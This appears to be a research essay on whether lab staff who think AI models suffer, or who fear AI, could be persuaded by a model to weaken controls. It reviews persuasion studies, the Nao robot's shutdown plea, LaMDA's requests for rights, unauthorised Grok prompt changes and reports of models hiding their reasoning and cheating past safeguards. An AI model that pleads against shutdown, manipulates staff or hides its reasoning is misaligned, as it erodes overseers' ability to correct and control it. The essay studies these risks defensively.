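*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

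The sources gave technical reasons. Training by trial and error makes models better at cheating for a higher score, including by getting round safeguards. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write out a misleading version. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were.

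An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed work on a recent model to improve security.

Alarmed employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter, and "many employees" could mean fifty or a thousand. Still, the report suggests that not everyone at frontier labs wants to set the models free. Frightened staff seem likely to resist a model that argues for more freedom, but they might be much easier to persuade if an outsider asked them for documents proving that management had ignored a danger.

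Fear doesn't always lead people to favour the safest policy either. One idea under discussion was to keep the strongest models inside the companies. This protects the public from misuse, but it leaves a model in daily contact with the few people who can change its restrictions. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### How each belief bears on particular controls

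Whether a belief threatens controls depends on which control is in question.

| Belief | What it gives a reason to loosen | What it gives a reason to keep or strengthen |
|---|---|---|
| AI will bring great benefits | Long release reviews; limits on medical or scientific use | Tests for failures that could cause a disaster and set the field back |
| Somebody will build it anyway | Rules that slow the lab but not its rivals | Protection of the weights, since a theft would help a rival |
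| AI systems may have moral status | Memory wipes, retraining, deletion, confinement | Slower development; monitoring for signs of distress |
| AI should eventually replace humans | Arrangements that keep humans in charge permanently | Tests of whether a possible successor has good values |
| Unreleased models are too dangerous | Secrecy about risks and incidents | Limits on training, access and release |

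The entries for moral status are the most likely to conflict with one another. Monitoring could reveal that a model is in distress, but a sympathetic employee might see constant monitoring as an invasion of the model's privacy. Slower development means fewer new systems that might suffer, but perhaps longer confinement for existing ones.

Staff can hold several of these beliefs at once, and the combination may matter more than any single one. One engineer might think a model is suffering but fear that a more powerful version would be dangerous. If the model argues for internet access, that fear gives the engineer a reason to refuse. A colleague might share the concern for the model but think powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does, and no longer trust management to listen. This colleague has less reason to wait for permission, because caution seems futile and complaining pointless. Both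 would score the same on a survey that asked only about AI consciousness.

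## Judging whether believers are easier for an AI to persuade

In the early 2000s, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky ran the AI-box role-plays, which did much to raise the fear that an AI could talk people into loosening its controls. Researchers have since tested how persuasive AI models are on tens of thousands of people, but have paid much less attention to whether prior sympathy with the message makes a difference. The answer seems to depend on whether "persuading" means changing an opinion or getting someone to act.

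### How persuasive models are

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. They moved 9.4 points towards the model's side compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start.

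Models were most persuasive when instructed to give people facts and evidence. In the most persuasive set-ups, they made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than one point. But the models had little information beyond each person's opinion, their reasons for it and some demographic details, whereas a lab's internal model could gather far more about an engineer in a year of daily work.

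*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is better evidence that GPT-4 could out-persuade an ordinary debater than that personal information made it more persuasive. In the experiment, 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4, and some of these opponents were given demographic information about the person they were debating. People who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81% higher odds of ending up in greater agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human without it. But the difference between GPT-4 with and without the information was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), according to an *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026).

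Human persuaders may do badly in such studies because they don't care about winning, so Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid theirs in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, while either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for an answer randomly assigned to be right or wrong. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude recommended 67.5% of the time and the one a human recommended 59.9% of the time. When the recommended answer was wrong, the figures were 45.7% for Claude and 35.4% for humans. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was clearly more persuasive than humans only when it argued for wrong answers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that studies disagree about whether models are more persuasive than people, and attributed much of the disagreement to context.

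Newer models have been more persuasive than professionals. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues and prepare in advance. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The debaters still trailed after eight hours of coaching. But when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human, its lead disappeared, so much of its advantage probably came from how much information it could deliver. Lab staff read model output all day without those limits on length and speed.

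*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model had a hidden goal while discussing public policy, investments or health supplements. In some conversations it also had instructions to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or false urgency. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead.

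In the policy conversations, Gemini used at least one of these manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when given only the goal. Yet the extra manipulation usually didn't change more minds or lead more people to act. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health. Its success varied so much between these ordinary topics that the results can't show how well it would argue for keeping its own memory.

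In all of these experiments, the researchers chose what the model would argue for, so none measured how persuasive a model would be if it pursued an aim of its own. AI companies have since released more capable models.

### Changing a mind and getting someone to act

If an engineer is already certain that a model suffers, the worry is that a conversation will get them to act on that belief, since it can hardly make them more certain. The most relevant evidence is in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 14,779 UK adults spent about seven minutes talking to a model about either a real petition or a neutral topic, and could then sign the petition with their name and email address. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points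 in the second.

The researchers found no correlation between how much a strategy changed people's opinions and how much it increased signing. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign (+16.2 points). Helping people plan when and how to act worked better (+21.2), as did leading them through a series of growing commitments (+20.6), which is also the approach Tom used on Lena. The researchers could compare only 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and 8 in the other, so they might have missed a modest relationship.

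Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who did. This suggests that believers' opinions are harder to change because they already mostly agree, but that they are easier to persuade to act, since they may need only a little encouragement.

This is the best available evidence that sympathy makes people more responsive to an AI. But it comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers did not commit to in advance. Signing a petition is also legal, free and quick, whereas an engineer who switches off a safeguard risks their job and perhaps prosecution.

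Believers might also respond more strongly without being any more persuadable. Suppose everyone has a score for how inclined they are to act, and acts if the score passes a threshold. In this invented example, each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is 0 among non-believers and 1 among believers. The threshold is 1.5 for signing a petition and 4 for breaking a serious rule. A persuasive conversation adds 0.3 to everyone's score.

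| People who act, out of 10,000 | Non-believers, no conversation | Non-believers, after it | Believers, no conversation | Believers, after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a petition | 668 | 1,151 | 3,085 | 4,207 |
| Breaking a serious rule | 0.3 | 1.1 | 13 | 35 |

The conversation affects everyone's score equally, but it produces more than twice as many extra signatures among believers as among non-believers, because more believers were already close to signing. For every 10,000 people in each group, it also leads about 21 more believers to break the rule and fewer than one more non-believer, although over 99% of believers still obey it. These numbers depend heavily on the shape of the curve, and nobody has the data to draw the real one. Still, the example shows why a lab should care about both how persuasive its models are and anything else that brings people closer to the threshold,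 such as a grievance.

A conversation can also leave behaviour unchanged. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), about 570 people took part in a study about sharing a possible £97 lottery prize with a malaria charity. Those seeking advice preferred the AI's to a human's, but neither changed how much they gave. In the experiments with canvassers, by contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. People who talked to it gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had a neutral conversation, while the canvassers raised donations by 7 pence.

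The instructions most likely explain the difference. The AI that gave advice about the lottery had been told only to discuss the decision and stay on topic, while Claude had a goal. If so, a model that only answers an engineer's questions about its welfare may have much less influence than one that is trying to get a restriction lifted, whether on its own or under instructions.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Fading would offer less protection against the theft of model weights than against spying like Montes's, which required her to stay persuaded for years. Copying the weights may take only an afternoon, so an insider could finish before having second thoughts.

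### The robot that asked to stay on

The experiment closest to the engineer's situation is also one of the oldest. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, had 85 people, nearly all of them students, spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small toy-like humanoid robot. Each participant planned a week with the robot and answered its questions about topics like pizza and pasta. The experimenters then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off. For about half of the participants, the robot responded with a scripted plea that began "No! Please do not switch me off!" and described a fear of the dark.

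Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on (30%), compared with 1 of the 42 who heard no plea (2%). Eight of these 14 people said they felt sorry for it, and six said they didn't want to act against its will. A few gave other reasons, such as curiosity or fear of doing something wrong. Most people who heard the plea switched the robot off anyway, but they hesitated for about 10 seconds on average, compared with about 5 seconds for those who heard no plea.

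The robot's plea made participants who had few negative feelings about robots take longer to switch it off, but made little difference to those who had many. It also seemed to delay technology enthusiasts more, though that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). These comparisons include only people who switched the robot off, so they don't show that sympathetic participants were more likely to leave it on.

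There seems to be no direct replication, but related studies have similar results. *It was Tragic* (2025), a study of how people react to a robot's shutdown, describes an experiment in which people with positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to do what the robot asked, and those with negative attitudes were more likely to switch it off. Horstmann and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which people hesitated three times as long before switching off a robot that had been agreeable and intelligent during a game.

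The experimenters let participants choose whether to switch Nao off, so those who left it on broke no rule. A firm instruction might have changed the result. Horstmann and colleagues also describe a study, modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which every participant followed orders to give a robot what they thought was the strongest possible electric shock, even though many felt sorry for it. A lab's rules about a model's memory are more like those orders than like the choice participants had with Nao.

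The students also had little at stake in ignoring or granting the plea. Leaving the robot on for another few minutes would harm nobody, and they had no reason to suspect that it was trying to manipulate them. Engineers who hear a similar plea from a frontier model know that it may be a product of training, and that granting it could have serious consequences. On the other hand, they may have worked with that model for a year.

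### Trust, attachment and belief in feelings

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which AI persuaded people less if they distrusted it. In the paper's own experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model instructed to change their views. Some first read a short warning that models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their views by about half but had no detectable effect on their general trust in AI, so people may be able to guard against persuasion while still trusting a model in other ways.

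Asking staff how much they trust AI could be a poor way to find those it can easily persuade. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played a model in training, which made them less susceptible to persuasion by AI in realistic scenarios. But neither their trust in AI nor how well they thought they understood it predicted who would be persuaded. A lab engineer who claims to distrust AI might be no harder to persuade than a colleague who says they like it.

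Attachment to a chatbot often goes with the belief that it has feelings. *Digital Companionship* (2025) compared users of Replika, a companion app, with users of ChatGPT. Replika users rated their chatbot about 1.1 standard deviations more sentient, but trusted AI only about 0.4 standard deviations more. People who think their chatbot is sentient may choose Replika in the first place, so the comparison can't show whether using the app creates the belief.

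Believing that a model is conscious may even make people less willing to take its advice. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, investigated whether people who attribute experiences such as emotions to a model trust it more. *AI and Consciousness* (2026), which reviews such research, describes a link between attributing experiences to a model and trusting it less, and suggests that people may see human-like flaws in an entity with human-like traits.

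This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, in which an engineer who thinks a model has feelings believes whatever it says. But people can grant a request from someone whose advice they distrust. Most of the students who spared Nao said they did so because they felt sorry for the robot or respected what it seemed to want. An engineer might reject a model's technical claims, yet give in when it appears to be suffering.

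In extreme cases, a user's attachment and a chatbot's statements about itself may reinforce each other. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of people who had developed delusions while using chatbots. All of them expressed affection for the chatbot and treated it as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply in its next three messages that it was sentient. The logs can't show what caused these users' serious trouble, or how often people form such bonds without harm.

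### What expertise and daily use might change

Lab staff know far more about AI than the public does, and this could protect them, as Levy and colleagues expect. In contests between AI and expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The smaller lead doesn't show that AI moved well-informed people less, because the human persuaders may have done better with them. Staff also presumably know everything in Orchinik and Rand's warning, but general knowledge may be less useful than a reminder just before a conversation.

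But expertise can also give people better reasons for what they already want to believe. An engineer who hopes that a model is conscious can point to little-known features of its design and answer objections that would stop an amateur. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* notes that Americans who were more familiar with AI attributed more consciousness to it, and cites Blake Lemoine as a reminder that technical expertise doesn't always prevent this. Familiarity may not be the cause, because people who find chatbots lifelike probably use them more.

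The expertise also has to match the argument. Knowing how to train a model helps an engineer check a claim about its test results, but not decide whether wiping its memory is cruel. Moral arguments may contain few facts that anyone can check, and people are bad at spotting false claims. In the contests with experts, participants were barely more likely to feel that a persuader had lied when a larger share of the persuader's claims were inaccurate (r = 0.05).

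Using a model daily could make staff more or less resistant to its persuasion. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude's lead over paid human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. People who stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one were less likely to follow it afterwards (60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6%). A similar experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. An engineer who has watched a model make hundreds of mistakes may be just as wary of its arguments.

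However, the researchers had instructed Claude to argue for the wrong answer about half the time. An engineer who uses a model to fix difficult bugs every day has good reason to trust it more each month. They might then also trust it on subjects where it hasn't earned that trust, such as its own welfare.

Nobody has measured what happens when a model returns to the same argument over months. Persuasion that fades after one conversation might last if the model kept repeating the argument, or people might get bored and stop listening. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects that persisted at a follow-up, but it had only 53 participants, 47 of whom came back. Participants in these experiments usually face the persuader alone, but an engineer can take a troubling argument to colleagues, who may spot a flaw in it or share the same belief.

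### A study with lab staff

Outside researchers could run the direct test that is still missing by asking volunteers at several labs about AI and many other subjects, without sharing the answers with their employers. They would then compare people who think current models may deserve moral consideration with colleagues who don't, matching the two groups for role and access. The same design would work for other beliefs, such as the view that every month of delay causes deaths.

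Some months later, each volunteer would receive a request to let a model keep its memory between sessions. In one version, the reason given would be that wiping the memory wrongs the model. In another, it would be that an important customer has a deadline. Before the study, outsiders with no strong views on AI would rate arguments of both kinds, so that the researchers could choose one of each that seemed about equally convincing. The researchers could also vary whether the request comes from the model or from a colleague, to test whether the source matters.

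The volunteers could approve the change with one click, but the rules would require another team's agreement first. The main outcome would be whether they approved it without that agreement. The researchers would record open support for the request separately, because a belief might make people argue for the request more without making them more willing to break the rules.

For the decision to feel real, volunteers shouldn't know when it is coming. They could agree to an unannounced exercise sometime in the following year, much as many employees accept that their company will send them fake phishing emails. The software would look like the lab's usual approval system but couldn't change any actual restriction. Afterwards, the researchers would explain the exercise and let people withdraw their data. They would never give managers individual results.

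The study would need many participants. Suppose 20% of believers who receive the argument about the model's welfare break the rule, compared with 10% of people in every other group. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 340 people in each of four groups, or roughly 1,350 in all. That is slightly more than the 1,334 Anthropic employees who answered the company's survey in August 2026, and half of the study's participants would have to be believers. If the rate among believers who receive the welfare argument were only 15%, the study would need about 5,000 people. Giving each person several requests over a year would reduce these numbers, though anyone who recognised the first as an exercise would be on guard for the rest.

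People who agree to take part may be more careful than those who refuse, and no exercise can reproduce the decision to steal model weights. A smaller pilot could start with software engineers outside the labs who already approve permission requests from AI coding agents. They are much easier to recruit, and some of them probably also think the agents deserve better treatment.

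## Sorting the incidents at AI companies by motive

Until somebody runs such a study, the closest thing to direct evidence is past incidents at AI companies. The clearest public case of an employee acting on a model's behalf is Blake Lemoine's at Google in 2022. He disclosed confidential information, but he isn't known to have loosened any restriction on the model. In the best-documented theft of AI secrets, the engineer wanted to start a company. For each case, it helps to ask what the person seemed to want, whether they affected a control or a secret, and whether they had the right to do what they did.

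### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Lemoine had worked since 2021 with LaMDA, an internal Google model for building chatbots, according to Live Science. His task was to check whether it produced discriminatory language, but he also talked to it about religion, consciousness and the laws of robotics. LaMDA's replies included claims that it was a person and requests that Google treat it as an employee, not as property, according to InDaily Queensland's *I’m not a robot* (2022).

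Lemoine's questions helped to produce those answers. Just before LaMDA's best-known line, that it was "in fact, a person", he told it that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. Language models tend to give answers that fit the premise of a question, and he could probably have got an equally fluent denial by asking for one. So it isn't clear that LaMDA's answers persuaded him of anything, and he may have persuaded himself by prompting the model to put his own assumptions into words.

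Bloomberg News (2022) reported that Lemoine judged LaMDA to be a person "in his capacity as a priest, not a scientist". Google had ethicists and technologists review his evidence, and they were not convinced. This is what we would expect if prior beliefs make people more receptive to a model's words. But Lemoine had also spent months talking to LaMDA, and the reviewers presumably hadn't, which could also explain why they disagreed.

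Lemoine first raised the matter inside the company. SiliconANGLE's *Google suspends researcher* (2022) reports that he told Google LaMDA had become a person with rights and might even have a soul. He later wrote that it wanted Google's researchers to ask for its consent before they ran experiments on it. A lab that agreed to this could no longer test a model that refused. Of all Lemoine's requests, this one would have done the most to weaken a control, and he made it openly to people with the authority to turn it down.

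Lemoine also took steps outside the company. *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) reports his explanation that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer and he had only made the introduction. By his account, the lawyer came to his home, talked to LaMDA and agreed to represent it. If so, an employee had let an outsider use an unreleased model, a small breach of access. Lemoine also said he had given documents to a US senator's office, claiming they showed religious discrimination at Google. That disclosure had a different purpose, and the law may treat it differently.

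Google put him on paid leave in June 2022 for breaching its confidentiality policy. News reports disagree about which disclosure led to this. Lodewick says he had published transcripts of his conversations, while Bloomberg News says he had shared confidential information with third parties and went public after his suspension. The dates support Bloomberg's account, since he tweeted the transcript on 11 June, several days after the leave began. Google dismissed him in July.

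A Google spokesperson quoted in DW's *Google's 'sentient' AI* said the company had told Lemoine there was "no evidence that LaMDA was sentient (and lots of evidence against it)". Kahn (2022) reports in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* that outside experts overwhelmingly agreed.

Lemoine's defence of publishing the transcript shows how a belief can change what a rule seems to mean. Google might call it sharing proprietary property, he tweeted, but "I call it sharing a discussion that I had with one of my coworkers". If LaMDA was a colleague, its words were not Google's property, and repeating them with its approval was not a leak. On this view the confidentiality policy hardly applied, so he didn't have to decide that his cause outweighed it. An engineer who copied a model's weights could similarly describe it as helping a colleague to leave.

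Lemoine put Google's reputation and information about an unreleased product at risk. As far as anyone has reported, he did not copy LaMDA's weights, alter its training or give it new permissions. An accomplice could also have done little to help LaMDA, which only produced text. Many internal models now run code and work for hours with little supervision, so an employee with the same conviction could do more harm today by approving a single request.

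Lemoine was much easier to notice than the spies who acted on conviction. He told Google what he believed, argued for it, and went public after he failed to persuade the company. Fuchs and Montes hid their convictions from their employers. One man's behaviour can't show how other believers would act, but Google's managers deserve some credit because he felt able to tell them his view before he went public.

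### Linwei Ding's start-up

*AI Security Priorities* cites Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, as a thief acting for China's benefit. A judge has since thrown out the part of his conviction that concerned China.

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on its supercomputing data centres. Between spring 2022 and spring 2023, he copied text from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Software that checked only for Google's own files leaving the network might well have missed notes that appeared to be an employee's own.

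The files described the chips, networking hardware and software that Google uses to train large models. They did not include any model weights, so the theft could help a competitor build a supercomputer but did not free any AI system from its restrictions.

The evidence of ambition is strong. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that in about June 2022 Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was founding his own company in China and acting as its chief executive, while still employed by Google. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In November 2023 he pitched to investors in Beijing. The Wire China (2026), which sent a reporter to his trial, describes the career he dreamed of as "that of a successful entrepreneur".

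Prosecutors also had some evidence of loyalty to China. In late 2023 Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he planned to "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" that matched international standards. But applicants for government support have a reason to write such things, and Ding wrote this months after he had finished uploading the files.

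In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. At a hearing in June, Judge Vince Chhabria said it was "very hard" to infer what Ding had intended in April 2023 from his conduct that September or October. Prosecutors replied that Ding could have planned to work with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022. In August Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts and let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

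On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network.

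The acquittal doesn't prove that Ding felt no loyalty to China, because the judge decided only whether the evidence could support a conviction. But ambition is enough to explain everything he did, and it fits the order of events better than loyalty does. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government.

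Ding's case also shows how easily a motive recorded in a database can become outdated. Someone compiling cases in February 2026 would have seen that a jury had found him guilty of espionage for China, and might reasonably have recorded his motive as divided loyalties. By September, the same conduct supported only an entry for money or career.

### Xuechen Li's move to OpenAI

Xuechen Li helped build Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The company accuses him of taking its secrets when he left for a competitor. No court had ruled on the accusation by June 2026, so what follows is mostly xAI's account.

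According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), Li was one of its first 20 or so engineers and had access to every part of its technology. In July 2025 he received about $7 million from selling company shares. On 25 July, the day the last of the money arrived, he allegedly renamed and compressed confidential files, copied them from his work laptop to a personal storage system, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI says he admitted the theft in a handwritten document, with his lawyer present.

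xAI noticed on 11 August, during a routine review of security logs, as Bloomberg's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reported. That was 17 days after the alleged copying and 10 days after Li's last day at work. The company lists background checks, security training and restricted access among its precautions. If its account is right, none of them prevented the copying, and the log review caught it too late to stop him from walking out with the files.

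In September 2025 Li's lawyer accepted that the court would issue a temporary restraining order but worried that complying with parts of it could incriminate Li, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). xAI also sued OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit for good in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything or that Li disclosed xAI's secrets in a presentation during recruitment, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reported. The suit against Li and an FBI investigation were still open then, according to heise's *AI secrets*.

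A new job is the obvious motive if the allegations are true. Li had just become a multimillionaire, so debt was presumably not the motive, and a check of his finances would have found no cause for concern. xAI does not mention any beliefs he held about AI, but it had little reason to look for them. A company suing over trade secrets must show that the secrets were valuable and that the defendant took them, and his beliefs would not help prove either. Lawsuits of this kind will therefore tend to make thefts look motivated only by personal gain, even when some of the thieves also acted on their beliefs.

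### Unapproved changes to Grok

In two incidents at xAI, somebody altered the standing instructions that Grok receives before every conversation. Those incidents come closer to changing how a model behaves, which neither Ding nor Li is accused of doing.

In February 2025 users found that Grok had an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. He said the employee thought the change would help and made it without asking anyone at the company. xAI removed the instruction.

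In May 2025 Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects. xAI said that somebody had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised new checks to prevent employees from changing the instructions without review. It did not name the person or explain the motive.

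Political conviction is a natural guess in both cases, but only a guess. An employee might also have wanted to please Musk, which would be closer to ingratiation in Herbig's list of motives. xAI had a reason to blame one person acting alone, particularly for an instruction that protected its owner from criticism. No court or outside investigator has published an account that could settle this.

Even so, these incidents illustrate the danger better than the thefts do. If xAI's account is right, one person changed what a model would tell many users, acting on their own judgement that the change was good or useful. That person did not need a recruiter or a buyer, or have to take anything out of the building. An employee who thought Grok was suffering could have used the same access to give it different instructions about itself.

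### Leaving or suing over safety

People have also acted on concern about AI's dangers in lawful ways that damaged no controls. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X in September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes him as writing that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development.

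Coxon named no secret technique and isn't known to have taken or leaked any documents. He also seems to have given up money by leaving two months before he would have received his shares (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). Li, by contrast, resigned three days after receiving the last of his $7 million. Coxon's sacrifice makes his departure harder to explain as self-interest, though it doesn't show that he was right.

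Some people who agreed with Coxon stayed. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Anyone who treated Coxon's opinions as a warning sign would have to treat Hubinger's the same way, and would end up suspecting one of the people whose job is to make the company's models safe.

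Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says the company fired him for raising such concerns. In a suit filed in a California state court, he claims he repeatedly told his supervisors that xAI was failing to put safety first while developing Grok. He says the firing came in September 2025, shortly before he was to present safety issues to xAI's leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations. But if Kim is right, he was trying to strengthen the controls on Grok, and whoever decided to fire him weakened them.

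Documented cases involving successionism are much harder to find. *Worker at xAI fired for tweet about human extinction*, an anonymous forum post, describes an employee who lost their job over a tweet that readers took as support for human extinction. The post doesn't name the employee, give either side's account or mention any breach of security, so it isn't enough to establish what happened or why. Even if the story is true, it only shows how a company reacted to an opinion, not whether the employee would ever have acted on it.

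### Comparing the cases

| Case | Apparent motive | Control or secret affected | Authorised or lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemoine, Google, 2022 | Belief that LaMDA was a person | Confidential information; no known change to the model's restrictions | Google said he broke its confidentiality rules |
| Ding, Google, 2022–2023 | Starting a company | Trade secrets about chips and software | No: convicted of theft, and appealing |
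| Li, xAI, 2025 | A new job, if xAI is right | Allegedly, trade secrets about Grok | Not decided by June 2026 |
| Unnamed employee, xAI, February 2025 | A wish to help, according to xAI | Grok's instructions | Nobody approved it, according to xAI |
| Unnamed person, xAI, May 2025 | Unknown, possibly political | Grok's instructions and the review of changes to them | No, according to xAI |
| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | Fear of a race to superintelligence | None known | Yes: resignation and public criticism |
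| Kim, xAI, 2025–2026 | Concern about Grok's safety | None known | Yes: complaints to managers, then a lawsuit |

The thefts in the table look mercenary, but there are only two, and a court has ruled on only one. Suppose both were mercenary and are a random sample of all thefts from AI companies. Even if 78% of such thefts were ideological, the chance of drawing two mercenary ones would be about 5% (0.22 × 0.22). So the two cases are compatible with all but a very high share of ideological thefts.

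The known incidents aren't a random sample either. Prosecutors and company lawyers make thefts public by bringing charges or suing, and dissenters such as Coxon go public themselves. If an engineer quietly gave a model more memory and a manager quietly reversed the change, the incident would not come out in either way. Labs generally have no duty to publish such incidents, and a company about to sell shares to the public has a strong reason not to. The changes to Grok came out because users of the public chatbot noticed them, but nobody outside a lab would notice a similar change to an internal model.

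The record also contains little about people who work for a lab without being its employees. In April 2026, people gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor. A contractor's staff can have the same access as an insider, but a survey of the lab's own employees would not cover the beliefs of the contractor's staff.

Anyone judging a lab should therefore ask to see its internal incidents as well as the public ones, including minor cases such as someone widening a permission without approval. The reason the person gave at the time is especially valuable, as it was with Rocha and Laatsch. If people cited a deadline in 45 of a lab's 50 cases, its main problem is haste. If several people cited the welfare of a model, or the deaths that a delay would cause, the lab has evidence of a motive that has not yet appeared in any published case.

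## Deciding whether to screen staff for their beliefs

If a lab's records contained several breaches that staff had justified by citing a model's welfare, somebody would soon propose keeping everyone who shares their belief about model welfare away from sensitive work. How much this would help depends on how common the belief is, how often staff commit breaches, and how much the belief raises the risk. Nobody knows these figures for any real lab, so the numbers in the example below are invented.

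### Five hundred believers and two breaches

Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, and 500 of them hold the belief. Over ten years, two of the 5,000 will commit a serious breach, and each believer is five times as likely to do so as each non-believer. If *r* is a non-believer's risk, then:

(500 × 5*r*) + (4,500 × *r*) = 2

*r* is therefore 2 ÷ 7,000, or 1 in 3,500, and a believer's risk is 1 in 700. The 500 believers account for about 0.7 of the two expected breaches, and everyone else accounts for about 1.3.

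Excluding all 500 would prevent that 0.7 of a breach, so the lab would lose 700 people for each breach it prevented, 699 of whom would never have done anything wrong. About 64% of breaches would still happen, because non-believers commit them. If the lab replaced the 500 with non-believers, the replacements would sometimes commit breaches too, so it would lose 875 people for each breach prevented.

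The same steps work for other numbers. With *N* staff, *B* expected breaches, a share *b* who hold the belief and a risk ratio *R*, the number of people excluded per breach prevented (without replacements) is:

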